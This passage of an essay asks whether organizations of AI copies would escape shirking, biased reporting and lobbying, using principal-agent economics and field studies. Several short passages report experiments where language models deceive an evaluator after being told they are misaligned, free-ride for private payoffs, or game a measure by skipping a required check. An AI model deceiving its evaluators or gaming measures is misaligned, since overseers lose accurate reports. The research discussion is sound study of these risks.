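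A model whose goals conflict with its developer's may still share goals with its copies. If its goal is to keep its weights in use, every copy can share that goal. If its goal is to keep its own process running, two copies could compete for computing power. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that training can lead a model to identify with either its weights or a single process, though the experiments did not test the model's goals.

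*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), one of two cited works on relations between models, uses two games. In the first, a model playing a restaurant consultant advises a tourist who would prefer one restaurant, while another restaurant offers the consultant a 20% commission. In the second, a model learns from its instructions that it is misaligned and must either confess to an evaluator or deceive it. All four models tested chose to deceive the evaluator every time, even without an instruction to do so. But the deceiver and its target always came from different model families, and the instructions and payoffs created the conflict. The results support the claim that models will act on conflicting roles, which copies could also receive, but they do not show that copies would come into conflict without such roles.

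The other work, *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), is a position paper arguing that group interactions can misalign agents with human values. It calls for benchmarks to study the problem but does not measure conflict between copies.

Even a goal that starts out shared may not stay shared, which is why Shulman's employer replaces each copy before its values can drift.

Copies can also share goals only in part, which removes only some of the agency costs among them. Suppose each shop copy weighs its own branch's profit against the average as in OpenAI's formula, giving the average a weight of *τ* = 0.7. It will send a crate that costs its branch $2,000 and earns the other $5,000, because sending it requires a *τ* of only 0.57. But if sending the crate costs its branch $4,000, the required *τ* is 0.89, so the copy keeps the crate and the chain forgoes $1,000 in profit.

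## Why do people shirk, and would copies?

People shirk when the effort is theirs but most of the benefit goes to someone else, which is why the shop manager closes at six. Economists have described several ways this mismatch reduces a firm's output. Each depends on assumptions about the worker, such as a dislike of effort or a fear of losing income, and not all of them hold for a copy.

### Effort, risk and pay

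An owner who cannot see how hard a manager works can pay for results instead. If the manager kept all the profit and paid the owner a fixed rent, he would stay open an extra hour whenever the profit was worth his effort. But profit also depends on the weather, and one wet summer could leave him unable to pay his bills. A cautious manager would accept such a contract only at a very low rent, so the owner has to weigh stronger incentives against the cost of making the manager bear the risk.

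Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a simple model of this trade-off. Profit is *e* plus random noise with variance *v*, where *e* is the manager's effort, measured by the profit it brings in on average. Let effort cost the manager *c* · *e*²/2, so that each extra hour is more tiring than the one before. His pay is a salary *s* plus a share *b* of the profit. He dislikes risk to a degree *r*, which means that he values uncertain pay at its average minus *r*/2 times its variance. The variance of his pay is *b*²*v*, so the job is worth this much to him:

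*s* + *b* · *e* − *c* · *e*²/2 − *r* · *b*² · *v*/2

He adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it earns him. That happens when *c* · *e* = *b*, so *e* = *b*/*c*. The salary only moves money between the two of them, so the best share is the one that maximizes their joint gain:

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *r* · *b*² · *v*/2

The slope of this expression is 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *r* · *b* · *v*. Setting it to zero gives

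*b* = 1/(1 + *rcv*).

At that share the joint gain is *b*/(2*c*). If the owner could choose the manager's effort directly and pay a fixed salary, effort would be 1/*c* and the joint gain would be 1/(2*c*). They therefore keep a fraction *b* of the ideal gain.

Amounts in the table below are in thousands of dollars. Both *c* and *r* are 0.025, and the standard deviation of profit is 40, so *rcv* is 1.

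| Manager's share of profit | Profit from effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3/4 | 30 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| None, but the manager shares the owner's goal | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The best share is a half, which yields half of the ideal gain. Of the missing $10,000, the manager's risk accounts for $5,000, and more effort would have added the other $5,000. The loss depends on the numbers chosen, and would be only 9% of the ideal gain if *rcv* were 0.1.

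The last row is the case of a copy with the shared goal, if effort is as burdensome for it as for the manager. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when the principal and the agent have the same objective, the ideal result needs no incentive pay. The copy keeps the shop open for every hour that is worth the effort. It needs no share of the profit, so it has no private income at risk. The organization may still want to avoid gambles, but the copy would want to avoid the same ones.

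A copy could escape this loss even without a shared goal. Holmström points out that the ideal can also be reached if the agent does not mind risk, because the principal can then make the agent's pay rise and fall one for one with the result. A copy that cared only about its own branch's profit and had no bills to pay in a bad year might be such an agent.

### What effort means for an AI

The copy in the table still has an effort cost of $20,000. For a human manager, this figure represents tiredness and lost evenings. A language model's effort is mainly computation, which developers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model uses more tokens when it writes out more reasoning before answering or checks its work.

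Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, define effort as the number of tokens spent and the choice between a cheap model and a more capable one. They model accuracy as *M* · (1 − exp(−*kx*)), where *x* is the number of tokens, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach and *k* is how quickly accuracy approaches *M*. Each additional token adds less accuracy than the one before, so even a perfectly loyal copy should stop when another thousand tokens would cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

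An organization of copies pays for its copies' tokens, but the shirking agent in Sreenivas and Larson's model is a separate business that sells AI work, buys its own tokens and receives a share of the result's value. Suppose the seller would spend nothing for a share below 4%. If only one AI model is available, the buyer's most profitable offer is the square root of that minimum, or 20%. The seller then stops at 80% of the highest possible accuracy, although reaching 96% would maximize the buyer and seller's combined profit. Sreenivas and Larson's formulas imply that the seller buys exactly half the efficient number of tokens. If the buyer pays by the token instead, the seller gains from needlessly long reasoning. Both problems arise from how the buyer pays the seller, so a buyer who ran the same AI model in-house would have neither.

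Some experimental evidence also suggests that current models do not hold back effort to get better terms. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, for 240 runs in all. Prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. A policy of allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, the extra computing yields more successes per dollar only if the original success rate is below 1/4.8, or about 21%. Su's experiment could have missed a small effect of the prompts, but it suggests that computation limited the models more than motivation did.

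Training can still give a model something like a dislike of effort. Developers already train models to limit the length of their reasoning, for example by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. If the penalty matches the price of computing, the copies will economize as the organization would want. If it is too high, every copy will stop too early. This would look like laziness, but the developer could correct it by lowering the penalty, without offering any copy a bonus.

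### Free riding in teams

The two sisters would be more tempted to leave the late shift to each other if they had more partners. Suppose *n* partners equally split a profit that is the sum of their efforts, and each bears the cost of her own effort as in the model above. A partner keeps only 1/*n* of what her effort brings in, so she supplies 1/*n* of the efficient amount. Their joint gain falls to (2*n* − 1)/*n*² of the ideal, which is 75% for two partners, 19% for ten and 2% for a hundred. This loss does not depend on noise or fear of risk.

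A different way of dividing the profit would not solve the problem, as Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border (2004) sets out the proof in notes with the same title. Suppose both sisters work the efficient amount, so that the last hour each works brings in $100 and takes effort she values at about $100. To deter a sister from skipping that hour, skipping it must reduce her income by about $100. But the shop's total profit does not reveal who skipped the hour, so both incomes must fall by about $100. The sisters would then lose about $200 in total, while the shop has lost only $100. No rule that divides exactly what the shop earns can therefore deter both sisters.

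They could solve the problem by bringing in an outsider. Each sister might receive a fixed bonus in any year when profit reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, and the outsider would keep the rest. Either sister would then lose her whole bonus by skipping the hour. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners and workers are partly different people have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the partners.

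Copies with a shared goal don't need an outsider, because each of them counts the full $100. The theorem also constrains how developers train copies less than how firms pay people. Training rewards are numbers rather than money, so a developer can credit every copy with the team's entire result. But a developer could accidentally reintroduce free riding. If each copy in a team of ten receives a tenth of the team's score but bears the full penalty for the tokens it uses, training will teach it to do too little.

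Some current models free ride when their instructions give them a private payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's problem into a text game. An agent can earn 0.35 points by answering its own question, or it can give up those points and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger in another agent's case, which wins the team a prize of 1 point. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 points in total, so discovering the danger benefits the team but benefits the agent only if its share of the prize is above 45%.

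Malenfant varied the fee and the share while scripted partners played the other roles. Three of the five models tested this way (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra) started looking once their share reached about the predicted level. Sol never looked when its share was just below that level and always did when it was just above. Fable 5 looked in 98% of the cases where looking lost it points, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. But in a version of the game without scripted partners, Fable 5 usually kept its own reward, and its team never won.

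The partners in the first version followed a script, so the experiment did not test whether a model treats its own copies differently. But it showed that a capable model can adopt a self-regarding goal from a few lines of instructions and then shirk about as much as the theory predicts.

### Work that is hard to measure

Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, criticizes the basic model of effort and risk for assuming that what the principal values is easy to measure. Suppose the shop manager can spend effort *a*₁ on selling goods today and effort *a*₂ on treating customers well enough that they come back. The owner values *a*₁ + *a*₂, but the till records only *a*₁. If the burden of each activity on the manager equals half the square of the effort, the ideal is one unit of each, for a joint gain of 1. A manager whose pay depends on the till puts no effort into *a*₂, so the best the two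 can achieve is a gain of 1/2, even though the till is perfectly accurate and the manager does not mind risk.

The measure can also include activities the owner doesn't value. If the owner values only *a*₁ but the manager can raise the recorded figure just as easily by faking sales, the best contract again yields half of the ideal. In Gibbons's general version, one arrow shows how much each activity adds to what the owner values, and another shows how much it adds to the measure. The best contract yields a fraction of the ideal equal to the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrows. In both examples, that angle is 45 degrees.

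The problem is worse when the activities compete for the same hours. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because a builder who hurries to earn the bonus will neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which nobody can measure. In their model, if the neglected work is essential, a fixed payment is better than any bonus. This assumes that people will do some work willingly, and will divide their time as the customer asks if no part of the job pays extra.

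Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain a contrast in the fast-food business. A McDonald's or Burger King franchise holder pays the company a royalty of at most 10% of sales. The manager of a company-owned restaurant does nearly the same job but typically receives no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The franchise holder also owns the restaurant's future value, and so has more reason to protect it than an employed manager with equally strong sales incentives would.

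Firms that ignore this problem can lose a lot of money. The American bank Wells Fargo set its branches ambitious sales targets and measured their managers' performance daily. Holmström recounts that some managers opened accounts customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test results, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers.

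A copy that already shared the organization's goal would look after returning customers without a bonus for doing so. But copies acquire their goals through training, and developers can reward only what they or their software can score. A program can more easily check whether code passes its tests than whether another engineer could maintain it. Training could therefore recreate the problem with bonuses, because copies may learn to aim for what is measured instead of what the organization values.

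In a small example from Malenfant's game, Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly reviewed its own play and scores and rewrote its instructions to do better. Its team success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it looked for the hidden danger fell from 51% to nearly zero. The model had learned that the danger was always in the option with the highest visible value, so it could avoid the danger without looking. When Malenfant broke this link, the model succeeded only 12.5% of the time with the rewritten instructions, compared with 89% with the original ones.

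Training a copy on a poor measure causes a different problem from laziness. A lazy manager knows what the owner wants but does less of it because he has to make the effort himself. A copy trained on a poor measure may work hard and still produce the wrong thing. A salesperson who neglects returning customers to earn a bonus may also stop neglecting them when the bonus ends, but a copy keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it or changes its instructions. Identical copies would also tend to make the same mistake.

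A developer also can't copy the builder's fixed payment, because a model learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. The developer has to find better measures or rely more on other kinds of training, such as having the model imitate good examples.

### Supervision and the threat of dismissal

An owner can also watch people work. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that firms exist largely because teams are hard to monitor. When several people load a truck together, no one can tell from the result who did the lifting, so one person specializes in watching the others. That person keeps whatever is left after paying the team, which gives them a reason to watch carefully. Economists later preferred other explanations of why firms exist, but supervision is still one of the main ways to limit shirking.

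Supervision deters shirking only if a worker who is caught has something to lose. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, argue that workers who could immediately find another job at the same wage would all shirk, because being fired would not hurt them. A firm can prevent this by paying more than other firms do. But if every firm raises its wages, each hires fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers a reason to fear dismissal.

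To see what this costs a firm, let *d* be the yearly cost to a worker of working properly and *z* the yearly income of someone without a job. Let *q* be the yearly rate at which supervisors catch a shirker, *h* the yearly rate at which jobs end for other reasons, *u* the unemployment rate and *i* the interest rate. Workers will not shirk if the wage is at least

*z* + *d* + (*d*/*q*) · (*h*/*u* + *i*).

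Suppose *d* is $5,000, *z* is $20,000, *q* is 1, *h* is 15%, and *u* and *i* are both 5%. The firm has to pay $40,250, although $25,000 would be enough to make the job worth taking. Doubling the detection rate would cut the wage to $32,625. Society loses because some people who would gladly work for less remain unemployed, even though their work would be worth more than it costs. No firm will hire them because they cannot credibly promise not to shirk. The extra pay is not itself a loss to society, because the workers receive it.

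In principle, a firm could avoid the extra pay by taking a deposit from each new worker and keeping it if the worker shirks. Akerlof and Katz studied firms that cannot ask for deposits and found in several simplified cases that paying extra was cheaper than tolerating shirking early in a worker's contract.

The workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model are identical, but they still need supervision because each dislikes effort. If copies shared a goal, the organization could drop the extra pay and supervision that serve only to prevent shirking, though it would still have to check for honest mistakes. Dismissing a copy that did shirk would do little good, because its replacement would have the same weights and inclinations. Dismissal could help only as a threat, and only against a copy that wanted to keep running.

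Even without a shared goal, sameness makes performance easier to judge. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that output rose by 20% to 36% when a company that installs car windows moved from hourly wages to piece rates. It also explains that a fixed wage with a minimum standard would be fully efficient if workers were all alike and their output were visible. Because people differ in ability, any single standard is too high for some and too low for others. But one standard could suit every copy that did the same job with the same tools.

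Comparisons between copies would also be unusually informative. Holmström recommends judging workers against one another when the same outside events affect them all, because a colleague's results help separate effort from luck. Suppose nine-tenths of the variance in a branch's profit comes from weather that affects every branch equally. By comparing a thousand identical managers, head office could remove nearly all of that noise. In the model of effort and risk, this would reduce *rcv* from 1 to about 0.1 and raise the surviving fraction of the ideal gain from 50% to about 91%. But Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. A copy that wanted the highest rank would have a reason to keep a useful discovery from the other branches.

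## Why do people distort information and play politics at work, and would copies?

A hardworking manager can still cost the owner money by slanting his reports, because he usually has a stake in her decisions.

### How a small bias spoils a report

Suppose head office has to decide how many winter coats to send to the harbor branch. The best number for the chain is between 0 and 100, and head office considers every number equally likely. The harbor manager knows the exact number, but he always wants 10 more, because an empty rack embarrasses him and the chain pays for unsold coats. He can tell head office anything, and head office cannot check.

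Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something, a receiver makes the decision, and the sender's bias is the gap between the decisions the two would prefer. Let *t* be the best shipment for head office, *y* the actual shipment and *b* the manager's bias, all in hundreds of coats. Head office loses (*y* − *t*)² and the manager loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

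Exact reports cannot work here. If head office believed every figure, a manager whose branch needed 40 coats would say 50, and if head office subtracted 10 from every figure to correct for this, he would say 60.

A vaguer report can still be credible, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains. Suppose the manager says only whether his branch's need is below or above 30 coats. If he says "below", head office sends 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. If he says "above", it sends 65. A manager whose branch needs exactly 30 coats wants 40, which is 25 away from either shipment, so he doesn't mind which he gets. If his branch needs fewer, he prefers 15, and if it needs more, he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

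For any bias, the cutoff *c* has to make *c* + *b* fall halfway between the two shipments, *c*/2 and (*c* + 1)/2. This gives

*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the manager can say nothing credible, so head office ignores him and sends 50 coats. With smaller biases he can use more messages, such as "low", "medium" and "high". He can have *k* messages only if the bias *b* is below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)), so three messages require a bias below 1/12, or about 8 coats.

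Head office's expected loss is the sum of the cubes of the ranges' lengths, divided by 12. With a bias of 0.1, the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if head office learns nothing. The last column of the table shows what head office would lose if it let the manager choose the shipment.

| Manager's bias, in coats | Most messages possible | Expected loss if he reports | Expected loss if he decides |
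|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

Even a small bias can cause a much larger error. If the manager wants just one coat too many, the typical error in the shipment is about six coats. Copies with very similar but not identical goals could therefore still lose a good deal of information. A firm can often avoid most of this loss by letting the manager decide, provided head office keeps its promise not to interfere. In this example, delegating is better for head office until the bias reaches about 29 coats.

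The manager doesn't gain from the distortion either. Head office allows for his bias, so the average shipment is 50 coats whether or not he says anything useful. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of notes on such models, shows that the manager's expected loss equals head office's plus *b*², so he would be better off if he could make an exact report credible.

With no bias, exact reports are credible, which supports Dai's claim that copies "can just ask each other". But a shared goal does not guarantee good communication. If head office sent 50 coats whatever it heard, the manager would have no reason to report carefully, and if his reports were careless, head office would be right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists in these models. Both sides would prefer informative reports, so copies that share a language and a goal should escape it easily.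 If they failed to, the loss would be a coordination cost.

Goals that differ in only one respect can also distort advice. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who values every project exactly as the decision-maker does, but ignores what she could gain by rejecting them all. The adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the decision-maker, even when another would be better for both of them. A copy told to find the best investment for the harbor branch could be in this position if it gave no weight to what the money could earn elsewhere in the chain.

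### Lobbying and the rules against it

Employees also spend working time trying to change their superiors' minds. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), call the resulting losses influence costs. These losses include the time itself, bad decisions based on distorted information, and the money firms lose through the rules they adopt to discourage lobbying.

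Milgrom and Roberts argue that employees would not believe a boss who promised to ignore all lobbying. The people a decision affects often know the most about it, so the boss needs to hear from them. She may also want to change her mind later. For example, she might promise to promote whoever produces the most this year, but when the year ends, she would rather promote whoever is best qualified for the new job. Employees who foresee this spend the year polishing their credentials.

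Lobbying can persist even when it fools nobody, as Gibbons shows with a simple model. Suppose that neither head office nor the harbor manager knows how many coats the branch needs, and the manager runs a customer survey. He can inflate the result by, say, choosing flattering questions. Let *φ* be the weight head office gives the survey rather than its own forecast, so that each extra coat in the survey adds *φ* coats to the shipment. The shipment is right on average, which leaves the manager *b* coats short of what he wants. With squared losses, inflating the survey by one more coat is therefore worth about 2*bφ* to him. If inflating it by *x* coats costs him *x*²/2 in time and trouble, he stops at

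*x* = 2*bφ*.

If his bias is 10 coats and the weight is one half, he inflates the survey by 10, and head office subtracts 10. He can't stop inflating it, because head office would still subtract 10 from an honest survey and send five fewer coats.

Head office could refuse to look at surveys. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, calls this a closed-door policy and finds that it becomes more attractive as disagreement grows. In the coat example, let *V* be the variance of the error in head office's own forecast. Using the survey saves the two sides 2*φV* in total, while the lobbying costs 2*b*²*φ*². Head office should therefore ignore the survey if *V* is below *φb*², which is 50 here, meaning its own forecast is typically off by less than about seven coats.

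Firms use other rigid rules for the same purpose. Promotion by seniority and small pay differences between people of the same age both leave employees little to lobby for. Milgrom and Roberts found both in large Japanese firms, where these rules seemed to let employees take part in decisions without much lobbying. Some universities make each school live on its own revenue, so that a dean gains less by complaining that another school is richer. But such rules can also put less able people in important jobs and keep money from where it would do the most good.

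Rigid rules can also appear to cause the problems they limit. Powell notes that firms with more internal disagreement would both perform worse and adopt more restrictive rules. If such a firm chose its rules well, removing them would make it less efficient.

In this model, copies with the shared goal have zero bias, so they don't lobby, and head office gains by reading every survey. They wouldn't need seniority rules or closed doors to prevent lobbying. But a copy that wanted more stock or computing power for its own branch would have the same bias as the manager and the same reason to inflate the survey.

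Lobbying is also part of the answer to Hanson's puzzle of why a large company does worse than its divisions would as separate firms. Milgrom and Roberts argue that the power to intervene attracts lobbying. If division heads shared their chief executive's goal, she could keep that power without prompting them to lobby her over its use, which supports Dai's case.

An example from Milgrom and Roberts shows why shared goals might not be enough. In late 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive insisted on the same standard of pay for everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied the bonuses, and that executives mistakenly thought they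 could cut them safely. A copy at head office wouldn't face pressure from envious colleagues, but it could still misjudge the effect of cutting bonuses.

### Careers, credit and status

Some distortions come from the way organizations judge people. In Prendergast's model in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), incentives to work hard lead employees to agree with their boss. Suppose a buyer's research suggests ordering 60 coats, while his boss has a rougher estimate of 40. If nobody will ever learn the right number, she can reward careful research only by comparing his answer with hers, as Hanson explains in *Why Yes Men*. A buyer who knows her estimate will then report something closer to 40, and she will learn less from him. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its employees report honestly.

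A copy with no career could still learn in training to agree with its evaluator, as an employee might with a manager. If the person scoring its reports can judge them only by her own opinion, training will reinforce agreement with her.

Other problems depend on skill or knowledge being hard to replace. A manager with one gifted buyer may hide the buyer's talent so that head office doesn't move her to another branch. Hiding it would make little sense among copies, even selfish ones, because head office could start another copy of the buyer and leave the first where it was. The manager might hoard computing power instead.

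Hoarding knowledge can give one person power over a group. In *An Org Games Example*, Hanson describes a research project of about a dozen people, most of them with doctorates. A programmer he calls Sam owned the software but had only implemented other people's algorithms, so the group could have replaced him. Then Sam, without asking, rewrote his part with a new algorithm that nobody else understood. After that, the group could not take on a new client or grant without paying what he asked. Sam never showed that his algorithm was faster than the obvious improvements, and the project manager seems to have gone along with it to avoid a confrontation. A copy with the shared goal would have no use for such power, and head office could duplicate any copy along with everything in its context. But a well-meaning copy could still write code that others found hard to understand.

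Hanson's 2014 list of wasteful habits, *Firm Inefficiency*, has 22 entries, including yes-men. Dai thought most of them came from differences in values. One way to check a given habit is to ask whether people who cared only about the firm's success would keep it up. If they would stop as soon as they noticed it, and people in real firms have plainly noticed it, the habit probably depends on people having different interests. If they might sincerely believe it helped, it could simply be a mistake.

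| Likely source | Habits on Hanson's list |
|---|---|
| Divergent interests (10) | Raising productivity only under competitive threat; keeping employees everyone knows to be unproductive; rejecting outside ideas for which nobody inside can take credit; punishing people who bring bad news; rewarding yes-men; making takeovers costly to investors; hiring for impressive credentials over expected performance; rewarding braggarts; letting groups keep secrets from each other; paying consultants for predictable advice |
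| Could be plain error (5) | Too many meetings; too many job interviews; little remote work; cubicles; avoiding formal decision methods |
| Unclear (7) | Mergers that lose money; overpaid chief executives; lower ratings for staff whom the boss did not hire; few experiments; no records of whose predictions came true; pay that depends on height or weight; too many managers |

The motive is fairly clear when employees withhold bad news from their bosses. They know about the problem and could report it at once, but fear punishment. A copy that did not care how its superior rated it would report the problem. It is harder to tell why people don't keep track records. They may not want anyone to see how often they were wrong, or they may never have thought of keeping one.

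On this sorting, divergent interests account for ten of the 22 entries, so Dai's claim of "most" is right only if they also explain at least two of the unclear ones. That seems likely. Hanson suspects that the people closest to each inefficiency, and the coalitions that support them, tend to gain from it, but he also says that every example has a story that would explain it away. Copies that agreed only with one another could still adopt takeover defenses, because these can protect managers at the expense of investors.

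### Disagreement that only looks like politics

Some of what looks like politics in a firm is honest disagreement, and copies with different information would disagree too. Suppose the chain is considering a new line of raincoats. The harbor copy has asked 100 customers, and 60 want them. The hill copy has asked 300, and 120 want them. If the chain needs half its customers to be interested, the harbor copy will argue for the raincoats and the hill copy against them. An outsider might mistake this for a fight over the budget.

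When the copies compare their evidence, they find that 180 of the 400 customers they asked between them, or 45%, want the raincoats. If the two groups of customers were equally representative, copies with a shared goal would accept that figure and drop the idea. But a harbor copy that wanted the raincoats for its own branch would have a reason to leave out its 40 uninterested customers or find fault with the hill survey.

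In human organizations, concern for the organization's goals is often impossible to separate from self-interest. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the US Congress can't tell how much of a military spending request reflects concern for national security and how much reflects career ambition or rivalry between the services. Yet Congress still needs the military's information.

Lobbying can produce useful knowledge. Powell observes that people must be credible to persuade, so they may learn real facts about a problem in order to influence a decision. A firm that stops listening to lobbyists may lose those facts. Copies with a shared goal would have a reason to gather them anyway, and their superiors would have no reason to stop listening. Such an organization might therefore have more open argument than a human firm, but it would still need time and computing power to settle disagreements.

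## How much do shirking and self-serving management cost human firms?

No one has measured agency costs directly for a whole economy. Researchers have studied firms that changed how they paid or monitored their workers, and have compared firms run by their owners with firms run by hired managers. The estimates range from a percent or two of a company's value to about a fifth of a worker's output, and they don't all measure the same thing.

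### Piece rates for car windows

Lazear studied Safelite, the largest installer of automobile glass in the United States. Until January 1994, Safelite paid installers by the hour. Over the next 18 months it moved them to piece rates that averaged $20 a window, and promised about $11 an hour to anyone who would otherwise have earned less. Safelite's computers already recorded every installation, and most installers worked under both systems, so Lazear could compare the same person's output before and after the change. The data cover 3,707 installers over 19 months.

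Lazear's 1996 draft gives the gains from Safelite's switch from hourly pay to piece rates as 20% and 36%, but these are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, the gains are about 22% for a given installer and 43% for the whole workforce, which includes the effect of changes in who worked there. Lazear's published version of 2000 reports 44% for the workforce.

The last 21 windows came from a change in who worked at Safelite. Fast installers gained most from piece rates, so they became less likely to leave than slow ones, and the company could attract more of them. Paid sick hours also fell by almost 60%, nearly all because the people who took the most sick days left the company. This kind of selection doesn't end a conflict of interest, and part of Safelite's gain may have been another employer's loss. An organization of copies would get the same benefit by copying a capable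 worker, whether or not that worker was loyal.

That leaves 22% as the effect of incentives on effort. The gain at Safelite grew from about 34% at the start to about 73% after a year on the plan, which suggests it was not just the temporary speedup that sometimes follows any change. These figures partly reflect slower installers leaving. Quality did not obviously suffer. When a customer reported a defect, someone in the same shop had to fix it without pay, and colleagues pressed careless installers to improve or resign.

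Not all of the 22% was a net gain, because faster work is more tiring. A given installer's pay rose by about 10%. Installers could have kept to the old pace and collected the guarantee, so this raise is a rough upper limit on how much the extra effort bothered them. The company kept the rest of the benefit, and its profits rose.

Safelite's 22% gain is not an estimate of what the average firm loses to shirking. Fitted windows are unusually easy to count, and Safelite's managers switched to piece rates because they expected to gain. Suppose piece rates would raise output by 22% at ten firms out of a hundred and by 2% at the other ninety. If only those ten switch, a study of firms that switched will find a 22% gain, although the average across all hundred would be 4%. Lazear concludes that the method of pay matters, but that firms that keep hourly wages probably do so because measuring output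 would cost too much or quality would suffer. Safelite seems to have been using the wrong pay system, so part of the gain Lazear measured came from correcting a management mistake that other firms may not have been making.

### Invented pledges

A fundraising company has more trouble than Safelite checking whether its employees' work is real. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studies a company whose staff at 16 call centers phoned people to ask for charitable donations. The company paid callers more if they collected more pledges, and it paid them before the money arrived, so a caller could profit by inventing a pledge. To limit this, head office phoned back a sample of donors and deducted bad pledges from the caller's pay. Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few checks would be enough.

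In June 1994 the company began a secret experiment. At four centers it phoned back 25% of the donors but passed on only some of the results, so that the rate of checking visible to callers and their supervisors was 10%, 5%, 2% or zero. Before the experiment the rate had been 10% everywhere. The company classed a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied having pledged or had only wanted information. Callers learned their results at the end of each week, so they could not have noticed a change until the second week.

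| Checks that callers saw | Callers surveyed | Suspicious pledges, week 1 | Suspicious pledges, week 2 | Callers with more in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| None | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

At the center with no visible checks, suspicious pledges rose by half within a week, and 16 of the 39 callers had more than before. These counts are noisy, though, since a third of the callers at the center where nothing had changed also had more in the second week. The center with no visible checks had the worst record even before its callers could have known about the change, and the company had not assigned callers to centers at random.

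Better evidence comes from following individual callers through all 14 weeks, during which the company changed the visible rates again at three of the four centers. Nagin and colleagues compared each caller's behavior across weeks, using only the variation the company had created, and found that each unreported suspicious pledge led to about 0.7 more the following week. Across the company, suspicious pledges normally came to about 2% of verified ones, and removing all visible checks raised that figure by about 3 percentage points.

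Some people cheated as soon as they could, but many did not respond at all. Attitudes toward the company explain part of the difference. Among callers who thought relatively poorly of their employer, each unreported pledge led to 1.6 more the next week, compared with 0.9 among those who thought well of it. Callers who would struggle to find an equivalent job also responded more strongly than the others (1.3 against 0.7), although Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory of dismissal suggests they should be the most careful. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of them expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor self-control.

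Cheating also paid little. A caller with one suspicious pledge in a week earned about $41 more a month than a caller with none, or roughly 5% of average earnings.

An estimate that assumed people cheat whenever they would gain from it would therefore exaggerate how much copies could save. Human firms already get a good deal of honesty that they don't pay for. This company got it even though turnover was high, wages were close to what callers could earn elsewhere, and callers had little connection to the charities. Firms with stable jobs and work that people care about may get more of it.

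### Competition between callers

Rewarding people for beating their colleagues can make matters worse, as Holmström warned. To measure the effect, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, hired 81 people in Chicago for a single shift of raising money by telephone. Each caller had a list that mixed past donors with strangers from the telephone directory. Past donors pledged in 7.1% of calls and strangers in 0.6%, but the charity wanted new donors, and the instructions were to call everyone in order.

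A caller could skip calling a stranger and invent a result. Writing "wrong number" removed the stranger from the list, while "no answer" left the call to the next worker, who in the competitive version was the caller's rival. The researchers counted this as sabotage. Callers had no reason to think anyone would check, but the phones recorded every number dialed.

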